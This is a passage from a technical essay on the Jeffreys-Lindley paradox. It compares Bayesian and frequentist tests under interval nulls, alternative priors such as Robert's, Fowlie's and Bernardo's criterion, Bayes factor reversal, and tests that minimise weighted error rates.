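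BF01 = √((1 + nτ²)/(1 + nκ²)) · exp(−(z²/2) · n(τ² − κ²)/((1 + nκ²)(1 + nτ²)))

Setting κ to zero reduces the formula to the one for a point null. For any positive κ, the exponential approaches 1 and the square root approaches τ/κ as n grows with z fixed. The Bayes factor therefore eventually favours the peri-null at any fixed p-value, but never by more than τ/κ to one.

The limits are 3.2 and 4.5 in the two examples that Wagenmakers and Ly plot, because those peri-nulls are fairly wide. A peri-null with κ = 0.01 and τ = 1 has a limit of 100. At z = 1.96, the Bayes factor in its favor is 1.5 at n = 100, 27 at n = 10,000 and 98 at n = 1,000,000. Wagenmakers and Ly conclude that the conflict remains, although the support for the null is bounded.

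In this comparison, however, only the Bayesian has changed the null, while the frequentist's z still measures the distance from exactly zero. At n = 1,000,000 the observed mean is 0.00196σ, so a frequentist can reject the claim that μ is exactly zero while a Bayesian supports the claim that μ is close to zero, and both may be right. Lovric's comparison changes the null for both, so the peri-null result does not refute it.

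A frequentist could test the peri-null by treating μ as a random draw from the narrow distribution. Few would, because this gives an unknown constant a probability distribution. Even then, some conflict would remain. In a very large sample, the sample mean is practically equal to μ. If κ = 0.01σ, a sample mean of 0.0196σ would have a two-sided p-value of 0.05 under the peri-null. The Bayes factor would still favour the peri-null by nearly 15 to one, because the alternative spreads its probability over a range 100 times as wide.

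### At the edge of an interval

Lovric's argument keeps the sample mean a fixed number of standard errors from zero, so the mean moves inside the interval as the sample grows. *Resolution of the Jeffreys–Lindley Paradox via Interval Null Hypotheses* adds that, as data accumulate, Bayesian and frequentist tests both correctly retain or reject the interval according to whether the true value lies inside it. This holds for any fixed μ not exactly on the edge. But the original paradox fixes the p-value for the null being tested. For an interval null, the equivalent is a sample mean that stays a fixed number of standard errors outside the edge.

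*Connecting Bayes factor and the Region of Practical Equivalence (ROPE) Procedure* (2019) sets out the general Bayesian test of an interval, with one prior inside the interval and another outside. In this example, the interval has the same margin of 0.01σ. Half of the prior probability is spread evenly inside it, and the other half follows the standard normal curve outside it. With a million observations, the standard error is 0.001σ. If the sample mean is 0.01196σ, it is 1.96 standard errors above the interval's upper edge. The one-sided p-value against the interval is then 0.025, so a frequentist rejects the claim that the effect is negligible.

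The Bayesian calculation has two steps. The likelihood, as a function of μ, is a narrow normal curve centred on the sample mean, with 2.5% of its area inside the interval and 97.5% outside. Each part is then weighted by the prior density there. In units of σ, the density is 0.5/0.02 = 25 just inside the edge and about 0.20 just outside, so

posterior odds for the null = (25 × 0.025)/(0.201 × 0.975) ≈ 3.2

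The null has a posterior probability of 76%, although the test has rejected it. A larger sample makes practically no difference, because n no longer appears in the calculation. For large samples in general,

posterior odds = (density just inside/density just outside) × p/(1 − p)

where p is the one-sided p-value. The conflict comes from the jump in density at the edge, here a factor of about 124. With a margin of 0.1σ, the factor drops to about 12, and the odds at p = 0.025 are more than three to one against the null. With a margin of 0.001σ, they are 32 to one in its favour.

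An interval null therefore bounds the conflict and makes it rarer. If the prior describes how often effects of each size occur, then at n = 1,000,000, about one study in 800 has a 5% test of the interval reject a null that the posterior favours. For a point null with half of the prior probability at zero, this happens in about one study in 39.

Removing the conflict entirely requires a prior density that does not jump at the edge of the interval null. *50 shades of Bayesian testing of hypotheses* (2022) mentions the simplest way to do this, which is to use one continuous prior for both hypotheses. If that prior is the standard normal curve, the posterior probability of the interval null is 2.5%, exactly in line with the p-value. But its prior probability was only 0.8%, so the data have roughly tripled its odds, and the Bayes factor is still 3.2 in its favour. This prior therefore reconciles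 the p-value with the posterior probability but not with the Bayes factor.

A Bayesian who wants to give the null a 50% prior probability without a jump in the prior density at the interval's edges has to concentrate the alternative near the interval. A normal prior with a standard deviation of about 0.015σ puts half its probability within the margin. With this prior, the Bayes factor also favors the alternative, by about 35 to one. However, the prior practically rules out any effect above 0.05σ, and few researchers could justify that assumption before a trial.

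### One-sided tests

The same formula explains why Bayesian and frequentist tests often agree about the direction of an effect. Suppose we test whether the drug raises blood pressure, with null μ ≤ 0 and alternative μ > 0. With a flat prior, the posterior distribution of μ is a normal curve centred on the sample mean, with a standard deviation of one standard error. The area below zero is the posterior probability of the null, and it exactly equals the one-sided p-value. At z = 1.96, both are 0.025.

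A normal prior with τ = σ gives nearly the same answer except in very small samples. At z = 1.96, the posterior probability of the null is 0.083 for one observation, 0.031 for ten and 0.026 for a hundred. The posterior probability gets closer to the p-value as the sample grows, rather than diverging from it as it does with a point null.

Casella and Berger (1987) proved a more general result in *Reconciling Bayesian and Frequentist Evidence*. They looked for the lowest posterior probability that any prior in a given class could assign to a one-sided null. This minimum equals the p-value in some cases and is lower in others, so the p-value is at the boundary of the range of Bayesian answers or inside it. For a point null, the p-value can lie far outside that range. Berger and Sellke, for example, found a minimum of 0.30 at p = 0.05.

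Berger and Sellke drew a different lesson from Casella and Berger's reconciliation of the two schools on one-sided tests. If p = 0.05 is roughly the right measure of evidence in a one-sided test but has to be multiplied by ten or more for a precise null, nobody can interpret a p-value without knowing which kind of hypothesis it concerns.

In *Demystify Lindley's paradox by connecting P-value and posterior probability*, Yin and Shi (2021) try to extend the agreement to two-sided tests. In their example, a city records 28,298 male and 27,801 female births. The two-sided p-value for equal proportions is 0.036, yet the exact null has a posterior probability of 95% if its prior probability is 50% and the alternative has a uniform prior from 0 to 1. Yin and Shi replace the two-sided test with two one-sided tests and use a single flat prior. They double the smaller posterior probability and get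 0.036, the same as the p-value.

The doubled number is twice the probability that the apparent direction is wrong. It is not the probability that the proportions are equal, which is zero under a flat prior. If the numbers of boys and girls had been identical, the doubled number would have been 1, even though the prior still ruled out exact equality. The agreement is real for direction, but for the two-sided question it again depends on a redefinition.

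### A paradox for a single Bayesian

The two questions still differ when no frequentist is involved. Wagenmakers and Ly describe a purely Bayesian version of the paradox, which they also summarise in Bayesian Spectacles' *Everything You Always Wanted to Know About the Jeffreys-Lindley Paradox*. One person analyses three data sets with the same prior. Assuming there is an effect, each data set favours a positive effect over a negative one by 48 to 1. But the Bayes factor for an effect against no effect is 2 with 20 observations, 1 with 82 and ½ with 332.

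The contrast is stronger in the normal example at n = 10,000 and z = 1.96. If there is an effect, the odds are 39 to one that it is positive. Yet with even prior odds, the probability that there is no effect is about 94%. Almost all of the remaining 6% is on positive values, with less than 0.2% on negative ones. Someone can therefore be convinced that there is no effect and also that, if there is one, it is positive.

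These beliefs are consistent because the first compares only positive and negative effects, leaving out zero. The one-sided p-value closely tracks that comparison. Jeffreys accepted p-values for this purpose and treated the direction of an effect as an estimation problem, as long as there was no question whether the effect was zero. Where zero is a serious possibility, as with the photon's mass, a small p-value in a very large sample can be a good guide to the sign an effect would have if it were not zero, even when the effect is probably zero.

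## Can a different prior remove the conflict?

A Bayesian who thinks an effect may be exactly zero can still change the null's prior probability and how the alternative spreads its probability over other effects. Several statisticians have tried to remove the conflict this way. Some of their priors keep the Bayesian result near the p-value at every sample size, but they also prevent even a very large sample from strongly supporting the null.

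### More data and vaguer priors

In the running formula, the sample size n and the prior width τ appear only in the combination k = nτ²/σ², so

BF01 = √(1 + k) · exp(−(z²/2) · k/(1 + k))

The square root of k is the prior width in standard errors. As k grows, the exponential levels off at exp(−z²/2), while √(1 + k) increases without limit, so the Bayes factor can favour the null as strongly as one likes. Lindley showed this by increasing n with z and the prior fixed, and Bartlett, in his 1957 comment on Lindley, by widening the prior with the data fixed. At z = 1.96, n = 100 and τ = σ, the Bayes factor is 1.50. Multiplying either n by 100 or τ by 10 raises it to 14.7.

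Bartlett noted that a prior spread evenly over every possible mean makes the null certain whatever the data, which he called a "silly answer". Even a result five standard errors from zero, the usual standard for a discovery in particle physics, favours the null at n = 100 once τ exceeds about 27,000σ. Wagenmakers and Ly point out that Jeffreys had seen the problem in 1935, when he wrote that if nothing limits the range of possible values, no number of observations can establish a difference. In 1948 he added that anyone who suggests a parameter might be zero already presumes it is fairly small.

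In 1993 Robert defined the Jeffreys-Lindley paradox as the effect of an infinitely wide prior. Lovric objects that this is a different phenomenon, which he calls Bartlett's anomaly, and that Lindley was concerned only with the sample size, n. His main evidence is that Lindley's formula has no term for the width of the prior. This evidence is weaker than he suggests, because Lindley left the term out by mistake and Bartlett corrected him, but Lindley did vary only n. Robert later described both readings and called them mathematically equivalent, as the formula confirms. *Analogy making as the basis of statistical inference* also analyses the two separately, which is useful in practice because a researcher can avoid Bartlett's anomaly by choosing a finite width, but Lindley's conflict still appears once n is large enough. Lovric says the conflict also appears under several modern priors designed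 to avoid the anomaly.

Statisticians call a prior improper if its total probability is infinite instead of 1. A flat prior over all means is an example, and its height can be any positive constant c. In estimation this does no harm, because c cancels when the analyst rescales the posterior to add up to 1. In a Bayes factor for a point null, only the alternative contains c:

BF01 = (1/c) · √n/(σ√(2π)) · exp(−z²/2)

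An analyst can obtain any answer by choosing c. Robert doesn't find it paradoxical that the null is always favored in the limit of ever wider priors. He argues that someone who is completely undecided about the alternative has no definite value to prefer to the special value zero.

### Making the null less probable

Robert's 1993 proposal was to lower the null's prior probability as the alternative becomes more diffuse. He set the prior odds on the null equal to the alternative's prior density at zero. If T is the width of a normal prior, this gives

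P(H0) = 1/(1 + √(2π)·T)

The falling prior odds cancel the growth of the Bayes factor. If T is the prior's width in standard errors, the posterior odds on the null approach exp(−z²/2)/√(2π) as T grows. In that limit, the null's posterior probability is 5.5% at z = 1.96, close to the p-value of 5%, and 1.4% at z = 2.58, where the p-value is 1%.

However, the result depends on the unit in which the width is measured. If T is the width in multiples of σ, the posterior odds on the null are √n times as large as when T is in standard errors, and at n = 10,000 and z = 1.96 the null has a probability of 85%. The conflict disappears only if the analyst measures the width in standard errors, which makes the prior probability of the null depend on the sample size. With τ = σ, that prior probability is 3.8% at n = 100 and 0.4% at n = 10,000. Letting it depend on the sample size is one of the two options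 that Jeffreys called absurd in 1937.

Robert now also regards the construction as flawed because changing a density at a single point leaves every probability the same, so the density at exactly zero has no fixed value unless one also requires it to be continuous there. Villa and Walker (2015) object in *On the Mathematics of the Jeffreys-Lindley Paradox* that, as T goes to infinity, the null's prior probability goes to zero while its posterior probability stays above zero, although no data can raise the probability of a hypothesis that starts at zero. They show that other rates are no better, because the posterior probability goes to one if the prior probability falls more slowly than 1/T and to zero if it falls faster. They conclude that T must be finite.

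Their own weight for the null comes from information theory. Suppose the alternative is true and someone discards it. The loss is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which measures how much worse the null predicts the data than the true distribution does. Averaged over the prior, this loss is T²/2, and Villa and Walker turn it into a prior probability:

P(H0) = 1/(1 + exp(T²/2))

They then choose T to give the test a required type I error rate. If the Bayesian rejects the null when its posterior probability is below 5%, and wants to reject a true null 5% of the time, their equation gives T ≈ 2.1. They print 0.44, which does not satisfy the equation. The null's prior probability is then about 10%. In the running example, τ has to be 2.1 standard errors, which is 0.21σ at n = 100 and 0.021σ at n = 10,000.

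This reproduces the 5% test exactly, because the prior was chosen to do so. The paper defends matching a classical benchmark as a legitimate way to be objective, but also remarks that both schools reject when z² exceeds some constant and that "Bayes makes no contribution to this problem". A prior chosen this way describes a test someone wants to perform and gives little information about what anyone believes about the drug.

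### Not knowing the scale of the effect

Fowlie (2020), in *Objective Bayesian approach to the Jeffreys-Lindley paradox*, starts from a more natural idea. The p-value depends on z and not on n, so he looks for a prior that is equally indifferent to n. Changing the sample size should change neither the prior for μ nor the prior for the mean in standard errors, √n·μ/σ. The only symmetric density that meets both conditions is

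π(μ) = c/|μ|

This prior gives the same weight to every tenfold range of effect sizes, such as 0.001σ to 0.01σ and 0.01σ to 0.1σ. There are infinitely many such ranges in both directions, so the prior is improper. Fowlie therefore cuts it off at a smallest effect a and a largest effect b.

With a = 0.0001σ and b = σ, the Bayes factor at z = 1.96 is 0.83 at n = 100, 1.04 at n = 10,000 and 1.41 at n = 1,000,000. The normal prior with τ = σ gives 1.50, 14.7 and 146. The paradox returns when the observed mean falls below the lower cut-off, a. At a billion observations the Bayes factor is 34, and it then rises very fast. Fowlie concludes that a proper prior can delay the conflict, perhaps beyond any realistic experiment, but cannot prevent it.

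A researcher who does not know even the order of magnitude of an effect could sincerely hold such a prior, and would not have to revise it when n changes. But the data can then support the null only weakly. If the observed mean is exactly zero at n = 10,000, the Bayes factor for the null is only 2.0, compared with 100 under the normal prior. This is because the prior puts half of the alternative's probability on effects smaller than the standard error, which the experiment cannot distinguish from zero.

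The cut-offs still matter too. Fowlie shows that if the range is widened equally in both directions on a logarithmic scale, the Bayes factor for the null cannot exceed 4 in the limit. In fact it tends to 2 whatever the data, even if the observed mean is ten standard errors from zero. This is a milder form of Bartlett's anomaly.

### Testing how well the null predicts

José Bernardo objected to the lump of probability at zero itself. He argued that a test with such a prior is known to wrongly accept the null when the true mean is within a few standard errors of zero. For example, if the true mean is 0.0196σ and n = 10,000, the Bayes factor with τ = σ favours the null in 86% of samples. The 5% significance test also misses this effect, but in only half of samples.

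With Bernardo's alternative, the Bayesian Reference Criterion, scientists evaluate how much predictive accuracy they would lose by using the null in place of the true value, rather than whether the null is true. Sprenger (2013), in *Testing a Precise Null Hypothesis*, recommends this criterion as the best response to the paradox. He argues that an exact null is usually a useful simplification, so a scientist can accept it without believing it.

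The calculation has three steps:

1. For each possible mean μ, find the expected logarithm of the ratio between the probability of new data under μ and their probability under the null. For n new observations this is nμ²/(2σ²).
2. Average this loss over the posterior distribution of μ, using a continuous prior with no lump at zero.
3. Reject the null if the average exceeds a threshold d*, which represents the value of having a simpler model.

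With a flat prior in the running example, the rule is to reject if

(1 + z²)/2 > d*

At a given z, the expected loss does not depend on the sample size n, so a threshold of 2.42 reproduces the two-sided 5% test at every n, and a threshold of 13 requires five standard errors. This exact agreement with the significance test depends on step 1, where the imagined new experiment is as large as the original. If the new experiment always had 100 observations, the expected loss at z = 1.96 would be 2.42 after an original experiment with n = 100. After one with n = 10,000, it would be only 0.024, meaning that the null would predict the results of the next 100 patients very well.

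Sprenger applies the criterion to the psychokinesis data, where a uniform prior gave a Bayes factor of 12 for the null. The expected loss is 7.24, and he considers rejection justified. He does not infer psychokinesis, since a small bias in the random generator is a much more plausible explanation. But he also reports that Bernardo's conventional threshold corresponds to five standard errors. The observed deviation is only 3.6, so the null would not be rejected by that convention. Robert objects more generally that the theory does not supply the threshold.

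Robert himself looks to other scoring rules, including one by Aapo Hyvärinen in which the arbitrary constant of an improper prior cancels. When this rule is applied to the whole sample in the running example, with a flat prior, the null scores better whenever z² is below 2. This too is a significance test with a fixed level, about 16%.

### Estimating instead of testing

Andrew Gelman's solution is to estimate the effect in a single continuous model instead of comparing a point hypothesis with a continuous alternative. He wrote in *The marginalization or Jeffreys-Lindley paradox* that he considered the paradox already resolved. Yet Lovric quotes Gelman and Cosma Shalizi as concluding in 2013 that it "is really a problem without a solution". The two statements are compatible if the resolution is to give up the test.

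At n = 10,000 and z = 1.96, a normal prior with τ = σ and no lump at zero gives a 95% posterior interval from about zero to 0.039σ. Widening the prior to τ = 10σ barely changes the interval, while the same change multiplies the Bayes factor by ten. With plentiful data, estimation is far less sensitive than the Bayes factor to the choice of τ, and the interval shows directly that any effect is small.

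A very wide prior still causes a problem in estimation. In *The general problem I have with noninformatively-derived Bayesian probabilities is that they...* (2015), Gelman argues that flat priors make posterior statements too strong, and that adding prior information tends to weaken them. In the running example, a flat prior gives a 97.5% probability that the effect is positive at z = 1.96. A prior centred on zero and as wide as the standard error lowers this to 92%, and a prior half that wide lowers it to 81%.

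Estimation avoids the conflict because it assigns no prior probability to a value of exactly zero, so the data cannot make that value more probable. This is reasonable for a drug that surely has some effect, however small. But a physicist who wants to know whether the photon has any mass at all would get only an upper limit on the mass, which doesn't settle whether it is zero.

### The defence of a fixed width

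Bartlett proposed narrowing the prior under the alternative as the sample grows, an idea Jeffreys had already rejected. Wagenmakers and Ly object that this prevents the data from ever strongly supporting the null. If the prior is always 6.4 standard errors wide, so that z = 1.96 favours neither hypothesis, an observed mean of exactly zero favours the null by 6.5 to one whether there are 100 observations or a million. They add that Bartlett's appeal to how people plan experiments does not apply to observational data. Even in experiments, researchers may collect a large sample because they have the money, the data are easy to obtain online, or the subject is important.

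Bartlett's argument has some force when planners chose the sample size n because earlier work pointed to a small effect. But in that case the earlier work justifies the narrower prior, and it would justify the same prior if the trial stopped early or recruited twice as many patients. A prior whose width shrinks automatically with n therefore does not express an opinion about the effect held before seeing the data.

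The other common complaint, made after the observed effect turns out to be small, is that the prior was too wide. Wagenmakers and Ly reply that if analysts could always narrow the prior afterwards, no data could count against the alternative. The formula confirms this. When z is above 1 or below −1, the width that most favors the alternative is √(z² − 1) standard errors. At z = 1.96, this width gives a Bayes factor of 0.47 at every sample size, or about two to one against the null. When z is between −1 and 1, the best width for the alternative is zero, and the Bayes factor is exactly 1, which favors neither hypothesis.

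This argument shows that the width must not depend on the result. It does not tell anyone which width to choose beforehand.

### Two widths, two verdicts

That choice can decide which hypothesis the data favour. Lovric (2025), in *The Bayes factor reversal paradox*, proves that whenever z is beyond 1 in either direction, there is exactly one positive value of k at which the Bayes factor equals 1. He calls it the flip point, k*, and it satisfies

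(1 + k*) · ln(1 + k*) = z²k*

Narrower priors favour the alternative and wider ones favour the null. Every result significant at the 5% level has such a point.

Take n = 50 and z = 2, so that p = 0.046. An analyst who chooses τ = 0.8σ has k = 50 × 0.64 = 32, and

BF01 = √33 · exp(−2 × 32/33) = 5.74 × 0.144 = 0.83

A colleague who chooses τ = 1.5σ has k = 50 × 2.25 = 112.5, and

BF01 = √113.5 · exp(−2 × 112.5/113.5) = 10.65 × 0.138 = 1.47

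The same data favour the alternative under one analyst's prior and the null under the other's. The favoured hypothesis switches at τ = 0.99σ, almost exactly the default width in the running example. Lovric finds a similar result with the Cauchy prior used in common software. For these data, the default scale of 0.707 gives a Bayes factor of about 1.00, while a scale of 0.6 gives 0.9 and a scale of 1 gives 1.3.

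The reversal in this case is small. With even prior odds, the two analysts put the probability of the null at 45% and 59%, so neither should claim to have learned much. Analysts can disagree more seriously when the sample is large. At n = 5,000 and z = 1.96, Lovric obtains Bayes factors of 0.62 with τ = 0.05σ, 10.4 with τ = σ and 20.7 with τ = 2σ. Stronger results are harder to reverse in small samples. At z = 3, the Bayes factor favours the null only if the prior is wider than about 9σ when n = 100, or about 0.9σ when n = 10,000.

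Changing τ can remove the Bayesian's support for the null, but it cannot make a result at p = 0.05 strong evidence for an effect, as Berger and Sellke's bound implies.

Lovric uses the result to criticize claims that Bayes factors are objective. Robert Kass and Adrian Raftery called the Bayes factor a summary of the evidence provided by the data, and Lovric answers that it also summarizes the prior. He is right about the ordinary Bayes factor. A default prior width makes analysts agree on a number, but the width is a convention, like α = 0.05, and does not come from the data. The criticism does not apply to Steven Goodman's claim of objectivity, which Lovric also quotes, because that claim was about the minimum Bayes factor, the lowest value that any prior could produce. This minimum does not depend on τ, but it can never favour the null.

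Lovric adds that all frequentists at least compute the same p-value from the same data. This is true, but it does not settle what that p-value means at different sample sizes, which was Lindley's complaint. A more useful response is to report the flip point alongside the Bayes factor, so that readers can check whether their own view of plausible effects falls on the same side of it as the researcher's.

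### The price of agreement

The table compares the priors in this section that give zero a positive probability. The last column gives the probability of the null when the observed mean is exactly zero, the result most favourable to the null.

| Prior | P(H0) at z = 1.96, n = 100 | P(H0) at z = 1.96, n = 10,000 | Highest possible P(H0), n = 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal, τ = σ, even odds | 60% | 94% | 99% |
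| Normal, always 6.4 standard errors wide, even odds | 50% | 50% | 87% |
| 1/\|μ\| between 0.0001σ and σ, even odds | 45% | 51% | 66% |
| Normal, τ = σ, null weighted by the density at zero in standard errors | 6% | 6% | 29% |
| Normal, width and null weight matched to α = 0.05 | 5% | 5% | 20% |

The priors that agree most closely with the 5% test also most limit how much the data can support the null. This trade-off is unavoidable because, if the posterior probability depends only on z, an observed mean of exactly zero must give the same probability with a hundred observations as with a million. So no prior can both agree with a fixed-α test at every sample size and make a true null ever more probable as the sample grows.

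The two priors at the bottom of the table are hard for a Bayesian to justify, because they produce agreement by tying the prior to the standard error. Robert, who proposed one of them, now says that Bayesians need ways to test a null with limited prior information but have no reason to imitate p-values. The 1/|μ| prior is easier to defend, because a researcher may not know the scale of an effect, but it only postpones the conflict. Bernardo's criterion and Gelman's estimation are sound Bayesian methods for people who want to predict or measure, but they come close to the frequentist answer because they do not test whether the effect is exactly zero. If a Bayesian still asks that question and fixes a prior before seeing the data, the two approaches can agree in large samples only if the frequentist changes α.

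## What happens if a frequentist minimises both error rates together?

When a test's type I error rate α is fixed at 5%, a larger sample reduces only the type II error rate β. A frequentist can instead choose the test that minimises the weighted sum aα + bβ, where a and b reflect how much it matters to reject a true null and to miss a real effect. The resulting test is a Bayes factor test, and its cutoff rises with the sample size, as Jeffreys's did.

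### Two exact hypotheses

The derivation is simplest when the alternative also names one exact value, for example that μ is 0.2σ. Let f0(x) and f1(x) be the probability densities of the data x under the null and the alternative, and let R be the set of results that lead the test to reject. Then α is the probability of R under the null, and β is one minus its probability under the alternative:

α = ∫R f0(x) dx

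β = 1 − ∫R f1(x) dx

Multiplying by the weights and adding gives

aα + bβ = b + ∫R [a·f0(x) − b·f1(x)] dx

The b in front of the integral is the same for every test, so only the integral matters. Each result in R adds to the total if a·f0 is larger than b·f1 and subtracts from it if a·f0 is smaller. The total is lowest when R contains every result that subtracts and none that adds. So the best test rejects exactly when

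f1(x)/f0(x) > a/b

Neyman and Pearson's best test also rejects when this likelihood ratio is large enough, but they choose the cutoff that gives the desired α, so the cutoff changes with the sample size. Minimising the weighted sum keeps the cutoff at a/b and lets α change.

*Changing the paradigm of fixed significance levels* (Pericchi and Pereira, 2013) works through an example in which the data have a standard deviation of 3 and a mean of either −1 (the null) or 1. To get α = 0.05 and β of about 0.1, the statistician plans 20 observations and rejects the null when the sample mean is above 0.10. At that cutoff the data are 1.6 times as probable under the alternative as under the null, so the statistician implicitly treats a false rejection as 1.6 times as bad as a missed effect.

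The researchers then collect 100 observations, because these cost no more than 20. If α stays at 0.05, β drops to about 0.00000026 and the test rejects whenever the sample mean is above −0.51. A sample mean of −0.5 would therefore reject −1 in favour of 1, although it is three times as far from 1 as from −1. Those data are about 67,000 times as probable under the null as under the alternative. A statistician who keeps the original weights rejects the null only when the sample mean is above 0.02, with an α of about 0.0003 and a β of about 0.0005. The weights also help when data go missing. With only 10 observations, a fixed α of 0.05 gives a β of 0.32, while the original weights give an α of 0.10 and a β of 0.20.

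When the sample mean is −0.5, a frequentist who fixes α rejects the null, while one who minimises the weighted sum of the two error rates keeps it. Both use the same model and data, and neither assigns a probability to a hypothesis. Wagenmakers and Ly regard this as a purely frequentist version of the Jeffreys-Lindley paradox. Pericchi and Pereira likewise conclude that the paradox need not divide Bayesians from frequentists, since the choice of what to minimise is enough to produce it.

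### Many possible effects

In the drug trial β depends on the true effect, so a frequentist who wants a single β to minimise has to average over the possible effects, using a weight function w(μ) that integrates to 1 and describes how much each effect size counts:

average β = ∫ β(μ)·w(μ) dμ

Pericchi and Pereira show that the earlier steps still work. Changing the order of integration replaces f1(x) with its average over the effect sizes, m1(x) = ∫ f(x|μ)·w(μ) dμ, and the sum becomes

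aα + b·(average β) = b + ∫R [a·f0(x) − b·m1(x)] dx

The best test now rejects when m1(x)/f0(x) is above a/b. But m1(x) is the marginal likelihood of the alternative with w as the prior, so this ratio is the Bayes factor BF10. A frequentist who minimises the weighted error sum therefore rejects exactly when

BF10 > a/b

Wagenmakers and Ly expected frequentists and Bayesians to reach similar conclusions if the frequentists minimised both error rates together. If the frequentist's weight function is the same as the Bayesian's prior, and both use the same cutoff, they make the same decision in every sample.

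A frequentist may say that w describes which effects the trial should be able to detect, not what anyone believes, though critics dispute that the difference is real. A reviewer of Wagenmakers and Ly's article objected that a frequentist cannot average over the unknown mean. The objection does not apply to the example with means of −1 and 1, which needs no averaging.

A Bayesian can set a to the prior probability of the null times the loss from rejecting it wrongly, and b to the prior probability of the alternative times the loss from missing an effect. With even prior odds and equal losses, a equals b, and the test rejects when the posterior probability of the null is below one half. With even prior odds, rejecting only when that probability is below 5% requires a Bayes factor above 19, which is the right cutoff for someone who considers a false rejection 19 times as bad as a missed effect.

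### The running example

With τ = σ and a = b, the test rejects when z² is above

(1 + 1/n)·ln(1 + n)

The table gives the cutoff and the error rates for a range of sample sizes. The averages for β use the normal prior as the weight function. The last column gives the total for a test that keeps α at 0.05.

| n | Cutoff for z | α | Average β | Sum | Sum with α = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.624 | 0.104 | 0.376 | 0.480 | 0.495 |
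| 100 | 2.159 | 0.031 | 0.170 | 0.201 | 0.205 |
| 1,000 | 2.630 | 0.0085 | 0.066 | 0.075 | 0.099 |
| 10,000 | 3.035 | 0.0024 | 0.024 | 0.027 | 0.066 |
| 1,000,000 | 3.717 | 0.0002 | 0.003 | 0.003 | 0.052 |

In samples of up to about a hundred, the choice of test makes little difference. With fewer than 42 observations, the weighted test is more lenient than the 5% test. In large samples the fixed level is a disadvantage, because it keeps the total error at 0.05 or above however much data the researcher collects. *Adaptative significance levels in normal mean hypothesis testing* (2018) describes the general pattern, in which both error rates fall as the sample grows if the weights are fixed.

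Suppose the trial has n = 10,000 and gives z = 2.5 (p = 0.012). A frequentist who fixes α at 0.05 rejects the null, but one who minimises the sum of the two error rates does not. Over 10,000 trials of useless drugs and 10,000 trials of drugs whose effects follow the prior, raising the cutoff from 1.96 to 3.035 prevents 476 false rejections but leaves 86 more real effects undetected.

This advantage depends on the weight function. If every real effect were 0.025σ, the 5% test would have a β of 0.29 at this sample size and the weighted test a β of 0.70, so the 5% test would have the smaller total. The weighted test is best on average over the effects in w, but it can do badly if the real effects are much smaller than w implies.

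A researcher could also try to defend the 1.96 cutoff by changing a and b. With τ = σ, that cutoff is optimal at n = 100 if a missed effect is 1.5 times as bad as a false rejection. At n = 10,000 it has to be about 15 times as bad, and at n = 1,000,000 about 146 times. These ratios equal the Bayes factors for the null at z = 1.96. It is hard to see why missing an effect should become so much worse as the sample grows, especially since the effects that a very large trial misses are tiny.

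Some frequentists may dislike a test whose α can rise to 0.10 in a small sample, but the choice of weights can prevent this. Pericchi and Pereira prove that α can never exceed b/a times the power, because the test rejects the null only when the result is at least a/b times as probable under the alternative as under the null. Setting a = 20b therefore keeps α below 0.05 at every sample size. This cap is very cautious, since the actual α in the running example would be about 0.001 at n = 100.

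The weighted test also satisfies the likelihood principle, according to which results that might have occurred but did not are irrelevant. Pericchi and Pereira illustrate this with a coin that gives nine heads and three tails. In a one-sided test of whether the coin is fair, the p-value is 0.073 if the experimenter planned to toss it 12 times and 0.033 if they planned to stop at the third tail. With equal weight on every probability of heads from 0.5 to 1, BF10 is 2.7 under both plans, so a test with the same a and b leads to the same decision even though the two experiments have different error rates.

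### How fast the cutoff rises

The slow rise in the table is not peculiar to the normal prior. Datta, Polson and colleagues (2026), in *A New Look at Bayesian Testing*, prove that for any sufficiently regular prior the squared cutoff grows as the logarithm of n. In a large sample

z² ≈ ln n − ln(2πσ²·w(0)²) + 2·ln(a/b)

where w(0) is the height of the prior density at the null value. They derive this for equal losses, when a/b is simply the prior odds on the null, and add that unequal losses change the constant but not the growth.

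The logarithm comes from a balance between the two error rates. Suppose the cutoff c goes up by a small amount d. The type I error rate then falls by about 2φ(c)·d, where φ is the standard normal density. The effects that the test misses are roughly those within c standard errors of zero. Their share of the prior is about 2c·w(0)·σ/√n, so β rises by 2d·w(0)·σ/√n. At the best cutoff the weighted gain equals the weighted loss:

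a·φ(c) = b·w(0)·σ/√n

The right-hand side shrinks in proportion to 1/√n. Since φ(c) is proportional to exp(−c²/2), c² has to grow as ln n to keep up.

The prior affects only the constant in the squared cutoff, but that constant can be large. It is zero for a normal prior with τ = σ and equal weights. A Cauchy prior with scale σ has a lower density at zero, which adds 0.45 to the squared cutoff and raises the cutoff at n = 100 from about 2.16 to 2.25. A normal prior with τ = 10σ adds 4.6. Its cutoff at n = 100 is 3.035, which the narrower normal prior reaches only at n = 10,000. Two people can therefore agree on how fast α should fall as n grows but still choose very different levels for the same trial.

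The theorem requires a prior density that is smooth near the null value and positive and finite there. The horseshoe prior, which statisticians use when they expect most effects to be close to zero, has an infinite density at zero. Datta and colleagues find that with this prior the squared cutoff grows somewhat more slowly, as ln n − 2·ln(ln n). The prior must also stay the same as n increases. If its width shrinks in proportion to the standard error, as Bartlett proposed, the cutoff does not rise, and a fixed 5% level can be optimal.

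A single fixed alternative gives a much faster rise. If the mean is either zero or δ and the weights are equal, the test rejects when the sample mean is closer to δ than to zero. In standard errors the cutoff is

z = √n·δ/(2σ)

which grows with the square root of n. For δ = 0.2σ it is 1 at n = 100, 2 at n = 400 and 10 at n = 10,000, where both error rates are below 10⁻²². Such a test can afford so strict a cutoff because a large sample separates 0 from 0.2σ almost perfectly. When the alternative includes arbitrarily small effects, some of them are always too small to detect. The test will miss those anyway, and an α far below their share of the prior gains little.

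Minimising the sum of the error rates against one chosen effect does not reproduce Jeffreys's tests, which matters for the proposed reconciliation. At n = 10,000 and z = 5, the sample mean is 0.05σ. A frequentist who tests zero against only 0.2σ keeps the null, while a Bayesian with the prior τ = σ finds the data 2,700 times as probable under the alternative as under the null. A Bayesian would agree with the frequentist only if they also treated 0.2σ as the sole alternative.

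Clinical trials are usually planned around a single effect. Grieve (2024), in *Optimising the Trade-Off Between Type I and Type II Errors*, gives exact formulas for this case. If the planned effect is θ standard errors and ω = a/b, the best error rates are

α = Φ(−θ/2 − ln(ω)/θ)

β = Φ(−θ/2 + ln(ω)/θ)

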